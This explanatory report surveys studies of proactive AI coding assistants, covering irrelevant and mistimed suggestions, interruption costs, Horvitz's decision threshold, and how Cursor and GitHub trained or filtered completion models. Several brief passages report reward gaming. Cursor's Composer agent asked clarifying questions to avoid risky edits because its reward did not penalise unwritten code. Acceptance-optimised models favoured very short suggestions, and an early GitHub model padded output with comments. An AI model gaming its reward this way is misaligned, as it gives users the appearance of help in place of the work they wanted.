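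This is some of the most direct evidence that irrelevant suggestions, and not only wrong ones, put people off an assistant. But users of every version complained about relevance, so the complaints don't show that irrelevance caused the drop from 90% to 47%. Users could also call a relevant suggestion "distracting" if it came at a bad moment.

Students rejected only six suggestions outright, and those six look much like the offer to rename "t". Five proposed making the code more efficient or better organised. Students accepted eight others of the same kind, though accepting one only added it to the chat for further questions. Most tasks asked for working code, but one, a to-do list, also asked for a more efficient way of editing entries. The same kind of suggestion could be irrelevant to the shop task but right for the to-do list, and an assistant that hadn't seen the instructions couldn't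 reliably distinguish the two cases.

Students may have said nothing about correctness because the tasks were small and GPT-4o made few serious mistakes on them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the limited tasks played a part. The tutorial had also warned students that suggestions might be wrong, so they may have expected some errors. The students were also asked only for a brief comment on their ratings, not about accuracy.

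Developers on real projects do complain about errors. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that AI tools had made on proposed changes to open-source Python projects. They then read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 112 of these, developers replied that the code was the way it was on purpose. In 67 they said that the comment was incorrect, and in 12 that they had already dealt with the problem. (In another 114, they accepted the advice without marking it as resolved.)

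A comment that overlooks a deliberate choice still concerns the code under review, so it isn't strictly irrelevant, but it shows that the tool failed to account for what the developer was trying to do. Plainly irrelevant comments may be scarce in these discussions because developers don't bother to answer them. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, about 7%, received any reply.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a similar mixture of complaints. In its survey, 42% of developers said AI reviewers made nitpicking comments at least half the time, and 35% said the same of inaccurate comments. The students said nothing about correctness, which probably doesn't generalise to professional work, but their complaint about relevance resembles the developers' complaint about nitpicking.

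### Dilution or misunderstanding

There are at least two ways in which irrelevant suggestions could put people off the useful ones. One is dilution. Reading takes time, and the more irrelevant suggestions there are, the less often that time pays off. Reading every suggestion is worthwhile only when

share of suggestions that are useful × time a useful one saves > time it takes to read one

Suppose reading a suggestion takes ten seconds and a useful one saves a minute. Reading suggestions then saves time overall only if more than one in six is useful. If an assistant offers six suggestions and two are useful, the user spends one minute reading and saves two. If it adds 14 irrelevant ones, she spends 200 seconds reading to save the same two minutes, and would do better to ignore them all. This is the cry-wolf effect, with reading a suggestion in place of responding to an alarm. The user only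 has to think the suggestions aren't worth her time to start ignoring them, even if she doesn't think the assistant is stupid.

The other explanation is that she takes each irrelevant suggestion as a sign that the assistant has misunderstood her task. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that it understands, and that one in five of its suggestions will be irrelevant if it does and three in five if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, her confidence should fall to 57% after one irrelevant suggestion, 31% after two in a row and 13% after three. After the third, she expects 45% of suggestions to be relevant, down from 72% at the start.

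These numbers are invented, but they show how dilution differs from misunderstanding. With dilution, the share of useful suggestions matters, wherever the useless ones come from. If irrelevance is a sign of misunderstanding, a few bad suggestions early on can do a lot of damage and cast doubt on later ones that look relevant. Dilution can be addressed by making fewer suggestions or by showing summaries that people can reject at a glance, while misunderstanding requires telling the assistant what the task is and letting the user see that it has understood.

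A developer interviewed for *Level Up!* described something like dilution, saying that early versions of a code review bot had been "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". The remark doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the early comments could also have convinced people that the bot didn't understand their code. In the survey, of the developers who described how they responded to AI comments on code they were reviewing, only 4% said they mostly ignored them, and 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. They may keep reading the comments because reviewing is part of their job.

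The best evidence for misunderstanding comes from the writers in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Each suggestion began with a sentence about what the writer seemed to be doing, such as moving from general principles to examples. One writer said this showed that the partner was on the "same wavelength" and made him confident that its proposal would be relevant, since "otherwise it could just be like a random suggestion". But another said she already knew what she was writing and only wanted to know what came next. The study didn't test a version without the opening sentence, so these remarks explain how it might build trust but not how much it does.

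People with aphasia, a language impairment, described the same problem in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), a study of AI tools to help them communicate. They doubted how well the AI understood them, and irrelevant or repeated prompts frustrated them and reduced their trust. When one man said he went to London "for to eat", the system took this as "for Eid" and wrote a summary about celebrating Eid in London. He called it "weird". When a revised summary mentioned sushi instead, he called it "a really good sentence". The first summary was wrong as well as irrelevant, but he could see straight away that the system had misunderstood him.

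One of Chen's students, when asked how to improve the assistant, similarly wanted to give it the task description, because some suggestions had "a slight misunderstanding of the problem". Making the assistant's activity visible might also help. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a proactive programming assistant with 18 people. Unrequested help disrupted their work less when the assistant had a cursor showing where it was working and could attach its conversations to particular lines of code. The two features were tested together, so the experiment can't show how much the cursor contributed.

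### An experiment that would isolate relevance

The persistent version in *Need Help?* changed the waiting time, the number of suggestions and the prompts together, so students may have disliked the interruptions, the longer lists or a drop in quality after the guidance was removed. The experiment also measured perceived usefulness, not trust, and was too short to show whether students would still read suggestions the following week.

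A better test would keep the useful suggestions the same and change only what comes with them. Suppose programmers work on set tasks over several days, and in every session they all receive the same ten useful suggestions. Four groups would differ in what else they see:

| Group | Additional suggestions per session |
|---|---|
| Useful only | None |
| Irrelevant | 20 correct suggestions unrelated to the task, presented as help with it |
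| Routine tidying | The same 20, presented as the work of a separate checker that doesn't know the task |
| Wrong | 20 suggestions that bear on the task but are incorrect |

The irrelevant and routine-tidying groups would see the same suggestions in the same proportions, so dilution would affect them equally. If the irrelevant group lost more trust, it would probably be because its members thought the assistant had misunderstood them. The label would have to stay hidden until someone opened a suggestion; otherwise, the tidying group could skip the extra ones unread. Comparing the irrelevant group with the group given wrong suggestions would show whether irrelevance or error does more harm when they are equally frequent. The useful-only group would be interrupted less than the others, so its results would be harder to interpret.

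At the end, all four groups would receive the same suggestions, some good and some subtly wrong. The researchers would record which ones people opened and accepted, and ask them how many they had expected to be useful. This would measure trust and reliance separately, and distinguish programmers who had become more careful from those who had stopped looking at the suggestions.

Recent studies resemble parts of this design. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people rated an assistant that matched its help to their needs as more efficient, dependable and benevolent than versions that helped at mismatched or random times. Dependability and benevolence are much closer to trust than usefulness is. But the versions differed in when they helped, so the result is more about mistimed suggestions than irrelevant ones.

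Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Proactivity*, studied something closer to irrelevant content. They analysed the conversations of 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. Of the behaviours they examined, the model's unprompted switching to another part of the task was the strongest predictor of poorer work. They did not vary the switching experimentally or measure trust, and a professional who was already struggling might have had more disjointed conversations anyway.

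*Foundations of Proactive Agents* does measure trust while keeping the agent's work correct. Participants read logs of a simulated week in which an agent handled jobs such as grocery shopping, and they rated their trust on days 2, 4 and 7. In some logs the agent kept making suggestions after the user had told it to go ahead, and in others it went ahead when the user had asked to approve things first. The logs differ in intervention depth, or how far the agent goes unasked, but the agent always helps with a job the user wants done.

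## Suggestions at good and bad moments in a working day

A relevant suggestion can still fail because it comes at a bad moment. One of the few studies of this in ordinary work is *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, in which 15 professional developers used an assistant called ProAIDE for five working days. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had built ProAIDE into its code editor Fleet, and the developers used it on their own projects. (Fleet has since become the foundation of Air, a product for delegating coding tasks to AI agents, according to JetBrains Research (2026).)

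ProAIDE suggested ways to improve code, such as making it faster or less repetitive. It first showed a small notice, and the developer could open the suggestions in a chat panel, dismiss the notice or ignore it. An earlier version opened the chat panel automatically, which developers in a pilot test found intrusive. They also said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching to another task, not because they disapproved of them.

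### After a vague request, a refusal or a commit

Three events could trigger a notice. The first was an ambiguous prompt. Developers could select code and tell the AI how to edit it, and if a language model judged the request too vague to act on, such as "make this better," ProAIDE offered more specific improvements. The second was a declined edit. When a developer rejected a change she had asked the AI to make, ProAIDE offered alternatives or an explanation. The third was a commit, which is when a developer saves a finished unit of work to the project's history. ProAIDE then offered to review the changes. The researchers added this trigger after the pilot test, in which one developer said, "I separate writing code and optimizing it."

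ProAIDE showed developers 229 notices. They opened 52% of the 155 that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous prompt, and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of the notices that followed a declined edit. A developer who opened a notice was willing to look at the suggestions, but may not have used or trusted them.

The researchers conclude that timing is crucial, because a commit marks a boundary between tasks while a declined edit falls in the middle of one. But an ambiguous prompt also comes in the middle of a task, and developers opened notices almost as often then as after commits. With so few notices, the difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Declined edits stand out because the developer had just turned down the AI's help. One participant said the follow-up offers felt "like advertisement". Kuo's thesis on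 the same study, *Proactive AI in IDEs* (2025), adds that developers often dismissed these notices while already chatting with the AI, so some offers may have been redundant as well as mistimed.

### What the reading times compare

Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to deal with suggestions that ProAIDE offered and 101.4 seconds to deal with suggestions they asked for. These averages come from 33 chat sessions that began with a ProAIDE notice and 50 that developers began themselves. The paper's abstract attributes the difference to good timing, but the figures don't compare good moments with bad ones. They also leave out suggestions that developers read and rejected, because each measurement ran from when code appeared in the chat until the developer accepted or copied it.

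The two kinds of session also produced different kinds of code. The AI gave developers an example to adapt in 42% of the sessions they began and 15% of the sessions ProAIDE began. Most of the other sessions produced patches, which the editor could insert for the developer. Developers may also have asked for help with harder problems. To know whether unrequested suggestions are worth reading, we would also need to know how long developers spent on the useless ones.

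### Low trust and missing context

In a questionnaire at the end of the study, only 27% of the developers (four of the 15) rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% (seven) felt comfortable accepting them. Kuo's thesis gives slightly different figures, 32% and 45%. Yet about two-thirds said it was easy to see how the suggestions related to their work, and about as many said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster. Suggestions that are often wrong can still be useful if they take little effort to check. The developers answered these questions only once, so their answers can't show whether their trust rose or fell during the week.

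Many complaints concerned information that ProAIDE didn't have. It flagged code that one developer had repeated on purpose because the feature required it. Another developer said its suggestions would have made a neural network needlessly complicated. He also complained that a review of his commit merely presented a summary of his changes as suggestions.

After a commit, ProAIDE sent the language model the changed lines. After the other two triggers, it sent the open file, the selected code and the developer's request. The model could look up other files, but Kuo suspects that it didn't always use this ability well. One participant proposed including nearby open tabs and recently edited files. That might help the model follow the project's conventions, but other files won't necessarily explain why someone chose to repeat code. Missing context wasn't the only cause of failures. The same participant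 found that at least half the time ProAIDE failed, other chat assistants also got the answer wrong at first.

Kuo writes that trust fell when the assistant misunderstood the code and made irrelevant suggestions. Most of these suggestions were related to the task, so this report counts them as wrong rather than irrelevant, and better timing would not have fixed them. A commit may be a good moment for a review, but the reviewer still has to know why the code was written that way.

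### Why steady engagement can hide lost interest

Developers opened about the same share of notices throughout the study. This is not strong evidence that people keep looking at an assistant's suggestions over time, because developers who lost interest may have dropped out of the data. The number of machines with active use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth.

The overall rate at which developers open notices can stay the same even if they all lose interest. Suppose 18 developers each get the same number of notices. On the first day, ten of them open 40% of their notices and the other eight open 67%, which makes 52% overall. By the fifth day, the ten have stopped using the assistant and the eight open only 52%, so the overall rate, which now covers only those eight, is still 52%.

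These numbers are invented, and the missing machines don't prove that ten people gave up. Fifteen people completed at least five daily surveys, which appeared only after they had used one of the proactive features. The usage data were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match machines to people or follow one person's behaviour through the week. Participants also received a $150 gift card or a year's software subscription for completing the study, which gave them a reason to keep opening notices. Eight people kept using ProAIDE after the required five days, which is better evidence of lasting interest.

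The notices were also rare, at about 13 per machine over the whole study, so developers had far less to get tired of than the students who used the persistent assistant in *Need Help?*.

### How an interruption costs time

An interruption takes longer than reading the suggestion, because the developer also has to stop what she is doing, deal with the suggestion and find her place again. The programmer looking for the missing cent may be keeping track of a running total, the line she has reached and a suspicion about the discount code. If a suggestion box makes her lose the total, she has to add it up again. Pu and colleagues cite research finding that this delay in getting back to work, called "resumption lag", leads to errors and frustration.

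*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. A box that she can dismiss at a glance surely costs much less. But even a short delay affects whether suggestions are worth reading, because it adds a term to the condition for saving time:

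share of suggestions that are useful × time a useful one saves > time to read one + time to get back to work

In the earlier example, a suggestion took ten seconds to read and a useful one saved a minute, so one in six had to be useful. If the programmer also needs 20 seconds to get back to work, half must be useful. If she needs 50 seconds, even an assistant that is always right saves her no time. An assistant that interrupts at bad moments therefore needs higher precision than one that waits.

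Developers may stop reading suggestions that come at bad moments. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites a study in which developers often dismissed code completions unread because they were timed too aggressively. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites research that found interruptions fragment developers' attention, especially when the interruptions are unrelated to the task.

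Interruptions should be less disruptive at a commit because mental workload falls at the boundary between two tasks. Once the programmer has saved her fix, she no longer has to keep the running total in mind. The ProAIDE study's results are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not measure workload.

An assistant that waits for requests still causes interruptions, because the developer has to stop her work to write each request. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 17 developers which found that interruptions people start themselves can be more disruptive than those from outside.

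### Showing what the assistant is doing

Pu and colleagues used research on interruptions to design Codellaborator, their programming assistant with a visible cursor. Eighteen computer science students each did three Python tasks of up to half an hour, using a different version for each. One version only responded to requests. Another also offered help and edited code unasked, but gave no sign of where it was working. The full version did the same but added the cursor, a bubble with messages such as "Writing code...", and conversations attached to particular lines. After each task, the students rated the version from 1 to 7:

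| Version | Disruption | Awareness of what the AI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to requests only | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Unasked help, no visible presence | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Unasked help, visible presence and context | 3.78 | 5.44 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that the added features reduced disruption, but the drop in the average rating from 4.61 to 3.78 was not statistically significant. Neither was the rise in awareness from 4.17 to 5.44. Students did rate both versions that offered help unasked as more disruptive than the one that waited for requests. In interviews, eight students said the visible presence helped them follow what the AI was doing, while four found it distracting.

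As in the ProAIDE study, people dealt with help faster when they hadn't requested it. Students spent about 19 seconds per exchange on the AI's output in the two versions that offered unrequested help, compared with 34.5 seconds in the version where they had to ask. These averages leave out suggestions that students ignored, but include others that they didn't accept.

The assistant stepped in unasked 398 times. Students engaged with it in 53% of cases, ignored or didn't notice it in 35%, and were disrupted by it in the other 12%. They engaged most often when it stepped in after they had pasted in several lines (73%), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%). Finishing a block of code is also a task boundary, but students ignored about half of the messages that followed one. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed more help, so good timing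 did not make up for the lack of a useful suggestion.

The assistant also stepped in when a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the theory that an idle student has attention to spare. Students said the opposite was true, because they were often thinking through a design or a problem. The pattern of disruptions fits this. Debugging and refactoring (reorganising code that already works) made up 32% of interactions but only 9% of disruptions. Implementing planned features made up 38% of interactions and about a third of disruptions. Planning, reading and rearranging code made up less than a third of interactions, but must therefore have accounted for well over half of disruptions.

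This record doesn't distinguish bad timing from bad content, because Pu and colleagues counted a disruption only if the student also found the AI's action unhelpful and dismissed or undid it. A useful suggestion that broke a student's concentration would not have counted.

### Help when people need it

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* comes closer to isolating timing, because it changed the rule for offering help but kept the source of help the same. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Electrodes on two fingers measured changes in sweating, which rises with mental strain, and the computer tracked hesitant mouse movements. The system combined these signals into a score and offered help whenever it passed a threshold. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for a language model to explain.

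The three versions began with the same threshold but adjusted it differently after each question. In the well-timed version, the threshold fell if the participant got no offer of help and answered wrongly, making an offer more likely next time. It rose if they refused help and answered correctly. The badly timed version reversed every adjustment, so someone who refused help and didn't need it would get more offers. The third version moved the threshold at random. Each participant answered 20 questions with each version, in random order, and rated it afterwards.

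| | Well-timed | Badly timed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Efficiency rating | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Dependability rating | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| Benevolence rating (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The well-timed version did better than the other two on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The dependability questions covered, among other things, whether the system was predictable and met expectations, and the benevolence questions covered whether it would act in the participant's best interest. Better timing therefore improved people's expectations of the system, which are part of trust, as well as their willingness to accept its help.

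However, "badly timed" here mostly meant that the system offered help on the wrong questions. Every offer concerned the question on the screen, and 30 of the 32 participants said that the system did not disrupt their work. An offer on an easy question was closer to redundant than mistimed. The system also stayed silent on some hard questions. The well-timed version offered no help on an average of 21% of the questions on which people said they needed it, compared with 44% for the badly timed version and 43% for the random one. Some participants became frustrated while waiting for help that never came, so an assistant can also lose trust by staying silent once people expect its help.

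Even the well-timed version's decisions to offer help or stay silent matched what people said they needed only 61% of the time, against 43% for the badly timed version and 48% for the random one. People still rated it more highly, which suggests that better timing can be worthwhile even when an assistant sometimes misjudges what its user needs. But the session lasted about an hour, and a wrong answer to a quiz question does little harm.

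### Which design rules have support

The best-supported rule is to adjust offers to each person's needs and responses. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* tested it in an experiment where the same people used all three versions. But the system adjusted the threshold using the right answer to every question, which a programming assistant usually doesn't have.

Two other rules are based on what people did in the programming studies. One is to offer help when someone has just produced something to check, such as a commit, a pasted block of code or a program's output. The other is not to follow a refusal with another offer, though the evidence for this is only 39 notices in the ProAIDE study. Neither study tested the same suggestions at randomly chosen moments, so some of the differences in how people responded may come from what the assistant offered rather than when. A company could settle this by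 preparing a review of every commit, then showing half of the reviews immediately and holding the rest until the developer is busy with something else or has gone idle.

Other rules are based mainly on participants' comments. Students said that a visible cursor helped them, but the ratings were inconclusive. ProAIDE users asked for confidence levels on suggestions and a way to choose which kinds they would see, but the researchers didn't test either. The advice to leave people alone when they stop typing also comes mostly from comments, and it conflicts with evidence from *Need Help?*, where the standard assistant stepped in after a pause of only five seconds and most students liked it.

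Users also disagree about how much control they want over when help appears. One ProAIDE user preferred to call up help with a keyboard shortcut, while another, after an edit had failed, wanted the chat to open automatically.

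## Code completion that learns when to show nothing

A code-completion tool suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. It could do this at almost every keystroke, so its developers need a way to decide each time whether to show anything. The tool usually estimates how likely the programmer is to accept a suggestion, and shows nothing when that likelihood falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much a good suggestion helps the programmer and how much a bad one hinders them.

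### When an unrequested offer is worth making

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to compare the two. "Mixed-initiative" software lets either the user or the program take the next step, and several of the paper's twelve principles concern unrequested help. For example, a program should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, make its poor guesses easy to dismiss, and do less but do it correctly when it is unsure.

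Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar with the details filled in.

Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does nothing, and the user wants help or doesn't. Only two differences between these values affect the decision. One is the benefit of giving help she wants instead of withholding it, which we can call b. The other is the cost of giving help she doesn't want instead of leaving her alone, which we can call c. In code completion, developers usually take acceptance as the sign that she wanted help. As with acting on an alarm, showing a suggestion whose chance of acceptance is p pays when

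p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c, so the suggestion should appear only when

p > c / (b + c)

If a suggestion takes ten seconds to read and a useful one saves a minute, as before, then c is 10 and b is 50, and the threshold is again one in six. The program can apply this threshold to each suggestion before showing it, whereas a user can apply it only to the assistant's suggestions as a whole, because she has to read a suggestion to find out whether it is useful.

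The threshold rises when an interruption would be more disruptive to the user. Horvitz notes that it falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help is worse then.

The program can also ask the user whether she wants help before acting. A question bothers her less than an unwanted action but helps her less than a wanted one, so asking is best when the program is moderately sure she wants help. Suppose acting gains 10 points if she wants help and loses 10 if she doesn't, while asking gains 6 if she does and loses 2 if she doesn't. The program should then do nothing when the probability that she wants help is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 67%, and act when it is higher. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

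### How Cursor trained its model to stay silent

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, applied the same rule to its completion tool, Tab. Tab predicts the programmer's next action whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, 2025). Earlier tools used a separate filter to hide unpromising suggestions. Cursor's engineers instead trained the completion model itself to produce nothing when a suggestion would probably fail.

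They used a reward, which is a number that scores each of the model's outputs. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. With b at 0.75 and c at 0.25, the threshold is 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%:

| Chance of acceptance | Total reward for showing 100 suggestions | Total reward for showing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 − 22.5 = −15 | 0 |
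| 25% | 18.75 − 18.75 = 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 30 − 15 = +15 | 0 |

Nobody gives the model the chance of acceptance or tells it when to stay silent. It learns through online reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with real users:

1. Cursor gives the current model to users. Its output is partly random, so in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't.
2. Cursor records whether users accept each suggestion and calculates the reward.
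3. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Outputs with positive rewards become more likely in similar situations, and outputs with negative rewards become less likely.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted model and collects new data.

The third step uses a method called policy gradient. If π is the probability that the model gives to an output in a particular situation, and R is the reward, the parameters move in the direction

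average of R × ∇ log π

where ∇ log π is the direction that would make that output more likely. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 10% of the time. For every adjustment of strength 0.75 in its favour, there will be nine of strength 0.25 against it, so the model will make that suggestion less and less often. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 100%, so other outputs become more likely, including showing nothing. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the adjustments in favour outweigh those against.

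The fourth step is necessary because the calculation is valid only for output from the current model. Data from an older version would include many suggestions that the new version no longer makes. When the post appeared, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next adjustment.

The reward for showing nothing is always zero, whether or not the user would have liked a suggestion. So if a model has learned to show almost nothing in some situation, training can reveal that users would now accept suggestions there only if the model still occasionally makes one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

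### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

In September 2025, Cursor announced that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates, but suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them:

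| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| New model | 790 | 303 | 487 |

Users would see 210 fewer suggestions and reject 213 fewer. With other starting rates, the drop in suggestions shown is still almost entirely a drop in rejected ones. But users didn't necessarily accept the same suggestions as before. The new model may have withheld some good ones and produced better code elsewhere, so withholding suggestions may not explain the whole improvement.

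GitHub has published similar figures for next edit suggestions, a feature of its coding assistant Copilot that proposes changes to existing code. In 2025, GitHub tested three new versions of the feature by giving each to a small share of users and comparing it with the version then in use. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that both are relative changes and that users of the new and old versions had equal opportunities to receive suggestions.

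| Version | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub made the May version in response to developers' complaints about too many suggestions. It cut the number shown by almost a fifth without reducing the number accepted. The November version cut the number further, and apparently lost a few suggestions that developers would have accepted. GitHub made the model suggest edits less often by adding training examples in which the right response was no edit, and by adjusting the thresholds for showing a suggestion.

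A model can also make too few suggestions. GitHub first trained this feature on pull requests, finished changes that developers submit for review. The resulting model tended to leave unfinished code alone, often suggesting nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Some developers have also asked GitHub for a more assertive assistant that makes suggestions immediately and continuously.

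Cursor had a related problem with Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

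### Copilot's filters

Copilot had a separate filter by 2022. Thakkar, in *copilot internals*, took apart the Copilot extension for a popular code editor and found a small statistical model that scored each possible request for a suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request. The score depended on 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Code ending in an opening round bracket scored much higher than code ending in a closing one, presumably because a closing bracket often means the programmer has finished the expression.

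Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If they are right, a 15% threshold makes sense when an accepted suggestion helps about 5.7 times as much as a rejected one hurts. The 25% threshold in Cursor's example implies a ratio of three.

GitHub (2023) reported that a filter of this kind reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. A later version improved acceptance by a relative 6%, according to The Decoder's *Improved AI model boosts GitHub Copilot's code generation capabilities*.

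Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, estimated that a better filter could hide far more. They had two weeks of records from 535 people at Microsoft who used Copilot to write Python, covering 168,807 suggestions. They began by expressing Horvitz's threshold in terms of time:

threshold = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

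If checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, waiting for it takes none, editing it takes 5 and writing the code by hand takes 25, the threshold is 4/(25 − 5), or 20%. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if its chance of acceptance is higher than that. But these times proved hard to predict. The best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so the researchers based their filter on the chance of acceptance alone.

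The filter worked in two stages. The first used the code and the programmer's recent actions to decide whether to request a suggestion at all. If the first stage was unsure, Copilot would generate the suggestion and the second stage would examine it before deciding whether to show it. The researchers could make the filter more or less aggressive. For every 100 suggestions that Copilot had shown, two of the settings would have had these effects:

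| | Hidden | Hidden that programmers had rejected | Hidden that programmers had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious setting | 25.3 | 24.0 | 1.3 |
| Aggressive setting | 52.9 | 48.3 | 4.6 |

About 95% of the suggestions hidden at the cautious setting were ones that programmers had rejected, compared with 91% at the aggressive setting. Because programmers in the test data had accepted only 22.5 of every 100 suggestions, the aggressive filter would have hidden a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. The cautious one would have hidden about 6%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. The rate calculated from the table is 38%, since 17.9 accepted suggestions would remain among the 47.1 shown out of every 100.

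In this retrospective evaluation, the researchers used records of what people had already done to work out which suggestions the filter would have hidden. No programmer used the filter, so the results can't show whether people would have finished their work sooner or paid more attention to the remaining suggestions.

Later filters have run with real users. The one in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* used only data on programmers' behaviour, not their code. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter suppressed over 35% of low-value requests to the language model. Suppressing 35% of all requests would have raised the acceptance rate only to about 28%, even if programmers would have rejected every resulting suggestion. The rest of the rise may have come from programmers taking the remaining suggestions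 more seriously, which would be a sign of recovering trust. It could also have come from a change in users or tasks, or from the filter suppressing closer to half of all requests.

The most recent evidence comes from *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which reports experiments on randomly chosen Copilot users. Suppressing unpromising suggestions reduced the number each user dismissed by 22.4% and the number each user ignored by 5.8%, but the remaining suggestions took about 4% longer to appear. Delay matters too, since in another experiment a change that made suggestions about 11% slower to appear reduced the number accepted by about 8%.

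### Why acceptance is a poor target

The simple threshold treats every accepted suggestion as equally valuable. For the programmer looking for the missing cent, the rounding fix might save an hour, while the new variable name might save a few seconds some day. If the fix takes ten seconds to read, it is worth showing even at a 0.3% chance that she will accept it. A reward that accounts for size doesn't solve this, because the fix may be only one line long. A filter that uses recent rejections could make things worse, because she has just dismissed five suggestions and the filter would be less likely to show her the sixth.

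Training for acceptance also favours short suggestions. Suppose a model can write a five-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. All five lines will be right only 59% of the time, so the first line alone will have a much higher acceptance rate, although it saves her much less work.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained a model on Copilot's records to predict acceptance, then used it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for each of 164 programming problems. Showing the whole solution would have been best. But when the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the model chose a suggestion from the shortest fifth of the possible lengths for more than 60 problems, and a single token (a word or part of a word) for at least 40. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops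 being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also caution that Copilot's own suggestions may have been short, and that the model could have learned the preference from them.

GitHub had the same problem in practice. It originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that stays in the programmer's code. Other measures include how often Copilot shows completions and how quickly they appear. With a new model, accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, while the delay fell by 35%.

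Counting characters can distort training in the opposite direction. An early version of the new model wrote overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments. GitHub also rewards the model directly for relevance, which it defines as staying on task and fitting the file's purpose. Relevance is closer than acceptance to what the programmer needs, but the model still has to infer her purpose from the code.

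A rejected suggestion can still be useful. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) note that a programmer may reject a suggestion because its details are wrong, yet benefit because it reminds her of a function's name. They therefore trained their filter to allow suggestions whenever programmers had asked for one with a keyboard shortcut, even if the programmers then rejected it. By contrast, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) argues that because users of JetBrains's completion tool accept about 30% of the suggestions they see, the company could probably eliminate two-thirds of completions without much effect on users. That follows only if the filter can predict which suggestions users will reject, and if the rejected ones have little value.

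### The cost of losing the user's attention

Cursor's simplified reward counts only what happens to one suggestion. But a rejected suggestion may also make the user less likely to read later ones. If we call this future loss d, the threshold becomes

(c + d) / (b + c + d)

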